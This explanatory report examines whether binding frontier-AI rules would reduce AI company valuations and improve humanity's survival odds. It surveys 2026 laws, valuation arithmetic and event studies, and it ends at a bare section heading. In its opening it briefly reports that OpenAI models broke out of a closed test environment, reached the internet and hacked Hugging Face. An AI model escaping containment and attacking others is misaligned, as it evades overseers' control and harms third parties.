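# Binding AI regulation, company valuations and the chance of surviving advanced AI

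## The claim, the rules and the companies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that train them. How firmly governments should regulate it became a mainstream political question during 2026. In July, models at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). By then the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for regulation and President Trump was refusing it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

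Much of the dispute is about the claim that strong, legally binding rules on frontier AI would both lower the value of AI companies and raise humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI. A company's value here means what investors pay for the whole company, which for a listed company is the share price times the number of shares. Surviving means avoiding both human extinction and a permanent loss of human control over AI.

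Neither half of the claim implies the other. The first is about future profits and how investors price them, while the second is about AI systems and the people who build them. Evidence for one half is mostly not evidence for the other. Each half can be true or false for a given rule, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Chance of survival rises | Chance of survival does not rise |
|---|---|---|
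| Company value falls | Value lost, safety gained | Value lost, no safety gained |
| Company value does not fall | Both gained | Neither affected |

"Value lost, safety gained" is the claim as people usually mean it. A rule can reduce value without adding safety if it makes companies do work that catches nothing dangerous, or if dangerous development moves somewhere the rule does not apply. For a rule to increase both, investors need some reason to welcome it, perhaps that it binds every rival at once or prevents an accident that would have ruined the industry. "Neither affected" describes rules too mild to matter, but that cell of the table also has to include rules that enrich the leading firms and protect nobody.

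People in the dispute tend to hold one half of the claim more firmly than the other. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* comes close to holding both, since it calls for licensing and warns that a developer's spending commitments will become a reason to resist any pause. Trump calls the danger to humanity a hoax but accepts the first half, saying that regulation "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" (quoted in The New Republic's *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*). Many in the Trump administration fear that a pause would sink an AI-heavy stock market, according to a Politico article summarised in The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?* Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues for the second half and wants government-backed limits on the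 rate of progress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, rejects the first half in Anthropic's case and accuses the company of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* rejects both halves, arguing that regulation shields incumbents and that the alarm is a sales pitch for regulation.

Some who take the danger seriously reject the second half too. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* is a series of short stories in which heavy rules make matters worse. A commenter on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sees a significant chance that the strictest proposals would lead to totalitarianism or hand AI safety work to governments that do it worse than companies.

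### From disclosure to a halt

Much depends on what "strong" means. Rules on frontier AI can be ranked by how much they restrict a developer.

1. Disclosure: the developer publishes its safety plans and reports accidents, and may then release what it likes.
2. Outside audits: an independent party checks whether the developer did what it promised.
3. Approval before release: the developer may not offer a model until a regulator agrees.
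4. Limits on training or computing power: the law caps the size of a training run, the chips that go into it, or the use of AI to design its own successor.
5. A halt: officials can order a developer to stop training or to switch off a running model.

Binding strong regulation means legally enforceable rules that can delay, limit or stop the training or release of a frontier model. Approval requirements, limits and halts meet that definition. Disclosure and audit requirements do not meet it by themselves, though an audit that finds problems can give a regulator grounds for using a stronger power. A voluntary pledge is not binding regulation, however strict its wording, because no court will enforce it.

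### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is a disclosure law. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value and too small to move a share price.

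The rules are deliberately mild. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a bargain in which companies design their own precautions and the state gathers evidence for later rules. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that, as a result, frontier models don't have to meet any substantive standard before release. California has since passed two laws about AI auditors, one creating a class of state-credentialed auditors and the other creating a registry, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

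Illinois's governor signed a law on 6 July 2026 that requires large developers to submit to independent audits from January 2028. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) found no such requirement elsewhere in the United States. New York's RAISE Act requires disclosure rather than audits, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, less time than California allows.

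California may soon adopt several stronger AI rules at once. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations, listed in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), under which the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own successor without human input. Officials could also order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and the order would stay in force while a court reviewed it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the proposals need legislative approval and that California has no such shutdown power today. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move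 quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). But California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, and Moses explains that anything faster needs a two-thirds vote or a special legislative vehicle. Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down.

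Four nonprofit groups have asked a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). An injunction would bind the companies without a new statute, so courts could act before legislatures do.

The European Union has gone further than the American states. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out. These are disclosure duties, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can also evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide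 turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The power to block a model brings the Act within the definition of binding strong regulation, at least for release in Europe. The Act does not require developers to obtain a licence first, nor does it cap training.

The Commission has used these powers gently so far. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some were about the safety and security of models, and others, sent to more than 30 companies, were about copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. A July amendment to the Act postponed some rules, but those concern high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

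At the federal level, the United States has a pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The companies promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

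The accord has had deadlines since 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* mentions no penalty for missing either deadline.

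Congress has passed no comparable law. As first written, the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its two sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The rewrite would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, but the bill would still be on the two lowest rungs. The federal government can still stop a model without an AI statute. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

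### Whose value is at stake

"AI companies" covers four kinds of business, and one rule can help some while hurting others. Frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train the models, so approval rules and training limits apply to them directly. Chip makers, chiefly Nvidia, would lose orders if a rule capped computing power. Hyperscalers own the largest cloud data centres. They are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which rent computing power to other companies, and Meta, which builds data centres mainly for its own services and earns almost all its money from advertising. The last and largest group is firms that only use AI. A strict rule could keep a better model from them, or make the one they have safer to rely on.

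The groups overlap. Alphabet trains frontier models through Google, runs data centres and is one of Anthropic's two largest shareholders, alongside Amazon, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investor site. The companies are also tied by contracts. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. If a rule stopped Anthropic from training, it would still owe most of that money, so its shareholders would take losses before its suppliers did.

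Anthropic's value is also now the easiest to track. It was the first major AI lab to go public, in an offering that raised a record amount of money, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company sold its shares at $83, and trading began on 19 November 2026. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the price touched $115.10 that day and $73.85 on 25 November. On 4 December it closed at $126, which values the company at about $1.66 trillion, according to *Anthropic Aktie*.

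Published estimates of Anthropic's market value also differ widely. On 3 December, with the share near $122, CNA put it at roughly $1.63 trillion and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) at almost $2.2 trillion. The first figure implies about 13.3 billion shares and the second about 18 billion, probably because the larger count includes shares that do not yet trade. Percentage changes in the share price do not depend on the share count, but their causes can be hard to separate. The share rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that training of the next model would be delayed by six weeks for safety reasons. On the same day, Anthropic joined the main MSCI indices, which obliges index funds to buy its shares, and an analyst forecast strong growth. The price alone therefore does not show how much of the rise the delay explains.

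OpenAI has no share price. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company will hold off on a listing because of safety issues, according to Times Leader's *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI*. Anthropic has traded for only two weeks, so most of the market evidence about AI rules has to come from chip makers and hyperscalers, whose shares also move for other reasons. Nvidia, for example, lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in November in the days after its chief executive resigned over a personal scandal.

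### How likely is extinction?

The second half of the claim depends on how large the danger is, and informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Amodei has put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25%, which includes outcomes besides extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade is above 10%.

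Surveys give lower figures. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, polled 2,778 researchers and got median answers of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, and generalist forecasters with strong track records gave 0.38%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has called extinction from AI less likely than extinction from an asteroid. These surveys predate the escapes of 2026, and their questions cover different periods and different disasters, so the numbers are not directly comparable. There is also no record of past extinctions to check them against.

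A little arithmetic shows why the number matters. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe without the rule, *f* the fraction of that danger the rule removes, and *r* any new danger the rule creates. The gain in the chance of survival is then

*p* × *f* − *r*.

A rule that removes a fifth of the danger and creates none raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points if the risk is 25%, by 2 points if it is 10%, and by less than a tenth of a point if it is 0.38%. If the rule also adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of its own, say by shifting the work to less careful developers, the gain is still 1.9 points on Hubinger's figure of 10%, but on the generalist forecasters' figure of 0.38% the rule makes humanity slightly less safe.

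So two people can agree on everything a rule does and still disagree about whether it helps. But a high *p* does not by itself show that a rule helps. Some of those with the highest estimates believe the problem is so hard that most rules would barely reduce the danger, which makes *f* small. Removing a small fraction of a large danger can reduce the risk less than removing most of a moderate one.

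## How a rule changes what a company is worth

A share is a claim on the cash that a company will have left for its owners in all the years to come. Investors pay less for cash that arrives later, because they have to wait for it and because it may never come. The present value of a company is what all that future cash is worth today, after a markdown on each year's amount for the wait and the risk. If the cash grows at the same rate forever, the sum reduces to a short formula:

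*V* = *C* / (*r* − *g*)

*V* is the value of the company today. *C* is next year's cash flow, the money left after costs, taxes and investments. The discount rate, *r*, is the yearly return investors require to hold the shares. The growth rate, *g*, is how fast the cash flow rises each year. It has to be lower than *r*, or the sum of the discounted future cash flows would be infinite.

A rule can lower *V* in four ways. It can add costs, which reduces *C*, make the cash arrive later, slow the cash's growth, or make investors demand a higher return. Anthropic warns of the first three in its prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public. It says the rules it campaigns for could add compliance burdens, affect when it releases models and slow its growth (quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, Lansing 2026). Lawyers write such warnings to cover every possibility,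 so the prospectus doesn't show how large each effect would be, which is easier to see with a company that has simple numbers.

### One invented company

Suppose a developer expects a cash flow of $40 billion next year, growing by 7% a year, and its investors require a 10% annual return. The company is worth 40 / (0.10 − 0.07), or about $1,333 billion. The table shows how different rules would change that value.

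| What the rule does | Calculation ($ billion) | New value ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance takes 2% of cash flow every year | 39.2 / 0.03 | 1,307 | −2% |
| All cash arrives one year late | 1,333 / 1.10 | 1,212 | −9% |
| Investors require 10.5% instead of 10% | 40 / 0.035 | 1,143 | −14% |
| Growth is 6% instead of 7% | 40 / 0.04 | 1,000 | −25% |

Slower growth lowers a company's value far more than compliance costs do. A compliance cost takes the same share of cash flow every year, while the effect of losing a percentage point of annual growth compounds. After thirty years, cash flow is a quarter smaller than it would have been, and the gap keeps widening. The 25% figure assumes that growth never recovers. If the rule slowed growth by a point for five years and then had no further effect, the company would lose only about 4% of its value.

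Real developers don't grow at a steady 7%. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus. Its market value in early December was more than 200 times the annualized figure of $7.8 billion. The short formula gives such a ratio only if *g* stays within half a percentage point of *r* forever. Investors presumably expect very fast growth for some years and ordinary growth afterwards.

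Analysts handle this with a longer version of the formula, which Kurz, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Valuation When AI Shapes the Business Model*, write as

*V* = Σ *CF*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ + *TV* / (1 + *r*)ᵀ

*CF*ₜ is the forecast cash flow in year *t*. The analyst adds up these amounts until year *T*, then adds a terminal value, *TV*, for everything after that. When a company earns little now but investors expect it to earn a great deal later, most of its value comes from the later years, so its price is even more sensitive to growth than the invented company's.

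Kurz and colleagues argue that analysts often combine all their uncertainty about an AI company into one growth rate, so two analysts who disagree can't tell where they differ. They propose valuing each milestone separately, with its own probability, and listing regulatory cost as its own item. They tested the method on a single energy software firm, which shows that it can be used but not that it predicts prices. Still, it suits approval rules well, because a requirement to get approval before release brings a cost, a delay and a chance of refusal, and each could affect the company's value by a very different amount.

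### What compliance costs

The available figures for what rules would cost frontier developers are mostly outsiders' estimates, and for the mildest rules they are tiny. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate that a federal reporting rule, proposed by the Biden administration and later abandoned by the government, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They think audits would cost more, but still not much if the rules are well designed. Winter and Bullock favour such rules, and sending the email would cost less than producing the test results and security details that go into it.

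Official estimates of compliance burdens may not be much help either. An article from AEI, an American think tank, calls them "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked three chatbots to play compliance officers at companies subject to a Californian privacy law and a federal reporting rule, and they consistently predicted much higher burdens than the official estimates. This is a reason to doubt those estimates, but it doesn't show what the true burdens are.

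Testing models for dangerous abilities is the most expensive item on most lists of mild rules. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, argued that it was still too cheap, compared with training, to slow anyone down. The writer Scott Alexander made the same argument with numbers in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries at a large company, he estimated that testing would cost $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected for a future training run. People at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. Alexander thought the next round of rules, with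 outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1%.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough conversion from a percentage of training costs to a percentage of cash flow. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. One per cent of that is $97 million, or about 2.5% of its cash flow over the same six months. So Alexander's 1 to 2% of training costs would be about 2.5 to 5% of cash flow, more than the 2% in the table. The share would shrink if cash flow grew faster than research spending.

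A blog post titled *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* accepts most of Alexander's points but not this one. It argues that safety work can't be separated from the rest of a company's work, and that the "coordination friction" it creates slows the whole organisation. Its example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but according to the post strains the business far more than that share suggests.

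Some of this is double counting, since Alexander had already multiplied his estimate by ten to allow for complexity and delay. But the two also disagree about what friction does. Alexander treats it as a cost that takes a share of the budget without slowing the work, which lowers *C* in the formula. His critic thinks it slows the work itself, which lowers *g*, and even a tiny drop in *g* can do as much damage as the added cost. If the invented company's growth fell from 7% to 6.94%, it would lose the same 2% of its value as it would from the compliance bill.

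Neither side has measured how much regulation slows companies down. The Facebook example includes no estimate of this effect, and the post concedes that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. The dispute is also mainly about disclosure, testing and audits. Even if Alexander is right about those, his 1 to 2% figure doesn't measure the cost of a rule that can hold back a model or cap a training run.

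### Delays, once and repeated

A single delay lowers a company's value only slightly if it postpones cash without reducing it. If Anthropic's six-week training delay pushed back all its future cash by six weeks, the formula gives a loss of about 1% at a discount rate of 10%. That loss would be impossible to detect in the price of a share that fell by a third within a week of its debut.

A company that waits alone may lose customers as well as time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Sales also depend heavily on new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its prospectus came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

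That figure probably overstates what a late model would cost, because many of those customers had moved over from an older Claude and might have stayed with it. The analyst note *Anthropic* (2026), from the data company PitchBook, puts the half-life of leads on benchmark tests at six to twelve months, but argues that customers who have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into their own systems don't leave so quickly.

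Whether a delay repeats with every model can matter more to a company's value than how long it lasts. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic, explains that Amodei wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If the invented company got all its growth from one new model a year and a rule added two months to each cycle, it would grow by 7% every fourteen months, or just under 6% a year, and lose about a quarter of its value. A single two-month delay would cost it 1.6%. A real developer would lose less than a quarter, because it could do other work on the next model while it waited and because some of its growth comes from finding new customers for old models.

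A ban on training might even improve an AI company's cash flow at first. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and about four times as much on computing for research. If it stopped training and could stop paying for that computing, its cash flow would jump, but its shares could still collapse because investors would expect far less growth. In practice, it would still have to pay for much of the computing power because it has already committed to buying it.

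Investors' hopes for growth can fade without any rule. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth dropped from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, and that its expected valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October. Rivals were also cutting prices during those months, so slower growth can't explain the whole fall. When ordinary business news can lower a valuation this much, the effect of a rule is harder to see.

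### When investors demand a higher return

The discount rate includes a risk premium, the extra expected return that investors demand for holding a risk they cannot diversify away. People often say that unpredictable government action raises this premium. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the company and the government would soon make up, "and then in six weeks it'll happen again". He thought this kind of regulation discouraged research.

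The effect on *r*, the return investors demand, depends on which companies would be hurt. If officials are likely to single out one developer and spare its rivals, an investor can own all of them and lose little. The threat then lowers that developer's expected cash flow but gives investors no reason to demand a higher return. The risk of a rule that would hurt developers, chip makers and cloud companies together is harder to diversify away, because those companies make up a large part of the stock market. For the same reason, a clear law could lower *r* if it replaced a habit of sudden interventions, even if complying with it cost more.

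Adding half a percentage point to the discount rate lowers the invented company's value by 14%, so a rule's effect on that rate could matter more than any compliance cost. It is also the hardest effect to check, because no one can observe a company's discount rate directly. In principle, the rate should also reflect the chance of extinction, since shareholders should pay less for future cash they may not live to collect.

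### Why prices move before a rule exists

Investors don't wait for a law to pass. If they think a proposal has some chance of becoming law, the share price already includes part of the loss, and news about the proposal changes the price by roughly

change in the rule's probability × loss in value if it passes.

A 5% fall in a company's share price on the day a bill appears can reflect different expectations. Investors may think the bill has a 20% chance of passing and would cost the company 25% of its value, or a 50% chance of passing and would cost it 10%. The bill would do two and a half times as much harm in the first case, but the price falls by the same amount in both. Working out how harmful investors think a rule is requires a separate estimate of its chance of passing, for example from a prediction market.

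The day a law passes may be the least informative day for measuring its effect on a company's value. Suppose a rule would cut a company's value by 25%, and investors already give it a 90% chance of passing. When it passes, the share price falls by only about 3%, because it already reflected most of the loss. Someone who looked only at that day would conclude that the rule was nearly harmless. If a governor vetoes the rule instead, the share price should jump by 29%, even though the company's business hasn't changed.

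Investors also tend to learn more than one thing from a piece of news. When a government proposes emergency powers over AI models, they learn something about the rule, and perhaps also that officials have seen something alarming. The expected loss and the probability can therefore change at the same time.

The "loss if it passes" is measured against what would happen without the rule, and the company could lose value then too. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst asked about AI models going rogue listed lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among the ways investors could suffer. Alexander suggests that small rules now could prevent bigger ones after a disaster. If a mild rule costs a company 2% of its value but lowers the chance of a rule costing 25% from one in five to one in ten, its shareholders come out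 half a percentage point ahead on average.

### The same rule at four kinds of company

A law that capped the computing power developers could use for training would affect the value of developers, chip makers, hyperscalers and software firms through different parts of the formula.

The problem for a developer is that its sales can fall while its costs stay fixed. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, Kahn reports, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Most of Anthropic's computing commitments can't be cancelled. The amended prospectus lists total contractual obligations of $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

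Fixed costs magnify the effect of lost sales on cash flow. Say the invented company earns its $40 billion from $100 billion of revenue and $60 billion of costs that it can't cut. If a rule takes away a tenth of its revenue, cash flow drops to $30 billion and the company loses a quarter of its value, even if it then grows as fast as before. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that slower growth could strain Anthropic's liquidity and raise the risk of default. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites cloud agreements of around $450 billion over seven to ten years, so those reserves would cover two to three years of payments with no other income.

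The hyperscalers are owed money under these contracts. Anthropic has promised $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft regardless of actual usage, so a cap on training would not reduce those payments at first. The hyperscalers could also rent the freed-up computers to someone else, though probably at a lower price if every developer had to cut back at once. They would be in danger if the developer couldn't pay. Google and Amazon would also lose as shareholders. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI disappoints: falling share prices, debts that are harder to repay and promised revenue that is never paid.

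A chip maker may have more to lose than either, because its sales depend on how fast its customers are expanding. Suppose data centres hold 100 units of chips, replace 20 of them each year and add 30 more. The chip maker sells 50 units a year. If a rule stops the expansion, it sells 20, a fall of 60%, even though every existing chip is still running and earning money for its owner. A cap on training alone would reduce sales by less, because customers would have other uses for new chips, such as running existing models. A moratorium on new data centres would come closer to the 60% fall.

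A training cap would hardly affect most software firms. Kurz and colleagues treat ordinary use of chatbots and coding assistants as having no separate effect on a firm's value, because rivals can buy the same tools. A firm that has rebuilt its main product around a frontier model has more to lose, because part of its value depends on the model improving, but it might switch to another supplier. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones, and the Chinese company Moonshot sells one at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If the cap didn't cover those models, the software firm would lose little, though the American developer would lose a customer. A firm whose product the next generation of AI might have replaced would gain a few more years of sales.

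## What academic studies find about AI rules and share prices

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to regulation, so economists usually estimate a rule's effect with an event study, which compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return expected without that news. Researchers have used this method or similar ones to study AI rules in the United States, Italy and the European Union. The companies most exposed to a rule usually did worse than others.

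### How an event study works

The researcher first picks the day on which investors learned the news. They then estimate the share's beta, which is how strongly it tends to follow the stock market, using a long period of ordinary trading before that day, often about a year, called the estimation window. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise or fall by 1.5% when the market rises or falls by 1%. The estimation window usually ends some weeks before the news, so that leaks and rumours don't distort the estimate.

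The beta gives an expected return for each day around the event:

expected return = *s* + *β* × (*m* − *s*)

Here *s* is the return on a safe asset such as a Treasury bill, and *m* is the return on the whole market. The abnormal return is the share's actual return minus this expected return. Suppose the market falls 2% on the day a government announces a rule, and shares in a developer with a beta of 1.5 fall 5%. The safe return over one day is close to zero, so the expected return is −3% and the abnormal return is −2%. Looking only at the share price would mean attributing the whole 5% fall to the rule. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, because investors may need time to work out what a rule means.

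Researchers then check whether chance could explain the result. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error. By convention, a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one that far from zero only about one time in twenty.

Single shares rarely pass this test. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 1.5 percentage points a day, a rule has to move the share by about 3% in one day to stand out from the noise. Over ten days the move has to be more than 9%, because the noise adds up. Averaging over hundreds of companies reduces the noise, but by less than it would if their shares moved independently, because companies in the same industry tend to rise and fall together.

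Good statistics can't fix a badly chosen event. If investors expected the rule, the abnormal return shows only part of the harm. If other news arrived in the same days, the abnormal return mixes the two effects. To remove the effect of other news, researchers compare firms that the rule should affect strongly with firms it should barely affect, so anything that moves both groups equally cancels out. But any effect the rule has on both groups cancels out too, so the comparison shows which firms did worse, not whether companies as a whole lost value.

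### Biden's 2023 order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It told a federal agency to write standards for red-team testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. For developers, the order was mostly a proposed requirement to disclose their test results. The law firm Choate wrote in *The White House Issues Executive Order on AI* (2023) that it was unclear what regulation, if any, would follow.

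Kris Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured how American shares reacted to the order. Shen built a list of AI terms from the titles of 159,444 academic papers and measured each company's exposure to AI by how often those terms came up when its managers discussed results with analysts. Shen sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and estimated their betas over 250 trading days, ending 25 days before the order.

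Over the ten trading days after the signing, the most exposed fifth of companies trailed the least exposed fifth by 1.84%, with a t-statistic of −2.49. The gap shrank when Shen left out the largest fifth of companies. Shen concludes that regulation mainly threatens large companies that already rely heavily on AI. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 had the opposite effect, with exposed companies outperforming by 1.49%.

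The t-statistic implies a standard error of about 0.74 percentage points, so the true gap after Biden's order could plausibly be between 0.4% and 3.3%. Shen also found no significant gap after the presidential elections of 2016 and 2020, but this is weak evidence because the 2016 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the one in 2023.

The choice of days is a bigger weakness. The ten days begin the day after the signing, so they leave out the first trading day, when investors would normally react most. They also include other news, such as the international summit on AI safety that Britain hosted on 1 and 2 November. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose by almost 6% over the ten days, so small errors in beta matter. If Shen's method overestimated the difference in beta between the most and least exposed companies by 0.3, the rising market alone would produce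 a gap of about 1.8%.

Investors had also expected some kind of rule. Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order that looks strong*, describes a technology industry that had spent most of the year waiting for AI regulation. Share prices probably included part of the expected cost by October, so 1.84% probably understates what investors thought regulation would cost. But reporting test results costs very little compared with the value of a large company, so if the order did cause the gap, investors were probably reacting more to the chance of stricter laws later than to the cost of this order.

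### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority said ChatGPT had violated privacy law and ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI cut off users in Italy, then restored the service on 28 April after adding age checks and letting users object to the use of their data for training. The authority had given no public warning, so the ban's effect on share prices is easier to isolate than that of Biden's order.

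Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied how Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected Italian companies. They matched 228 Italian companies with 228 companies of similar size and profitability in the same industries in Britain and the rest of the EU. They used foreign companies for comparison, rather than subtracting the Italian market's return, because the ban might have moved the whole market. A company counted as exposed if it was in the information sector or in professional, scientific and technical services, where ChatGPT can help with many tasks. The researchers then compared the gap in returns between exposed and other companies in Italy with the same gap abroad.

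By this measure, the ban cost exposed Italian companies 8.7% over four weeks. Bertomeu and colleagues found losses between 6.8% and 9.2% when they changed the definition of exposure. One alternative definition used Google searches about AI in the countries where a company's shareholders lived.

The 8.7% is a relative gap, not a fall in share prices. Exposed companies outside Italy beat other companies by 4.7% during the same weeks, so the exposed Italian companies trailed other Italian companies by only about 4%. The rest of the 8.7% is the gain they missed by not keeping pace with similar companies abroad. A simpler comparison using only Italian companies gives a gap of 5.5%, of which 1.5 points appeared in the first three days.

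Even a 4% fall is large for a month without a chatbot. The invented company from the previous section earns only 0.25% of its value in a month, so losing all its earnings during a month-long ban would not explain a 4% fall. Either investors feared lasting restrictions or something else hit these companies at the same time. The shares of exposed companies did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors were still worried about privacy rules, but the lack of a recovery also makes another cause more likely.

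The researchers checked several other explanations. They got similar results when they compared only with British companies, which matters because France, Spain and Germany announced their own investigations of ChatGPT in April. They also found that exposed companies did no worse than others in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt. So exposed companies' shares don't seem to fall more whenever Italy gets bad news. But the calculation gives large companies more weight, so unrelated bad news at a few of them could still explain part of the gap.

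The estimate of the loss comes from an October 2023 working paper. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a later version published in an academic journal. Its abstract says analysts issued fewer and less accurate forecasts during the ban, but doesn't mention a loss in company value.

Small and young companies did worst in Italy. Exposure aside, small companies lost about 7% relative to large ones. After Biden's order, large companies seem to have driven the gap instead. The difference makes sense because Biden's order targeted companies that make AI, which tend to be big, while Italy took a cheap tool away from companies that use AI. Bertomeu and colleagues think small firms had been using the tool to catch up with larger rivals. If so, the ban protected established companies from competition, which may be why the Italian stock market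 as a whole did not react significantly.

### Gains from the EU's AI Act

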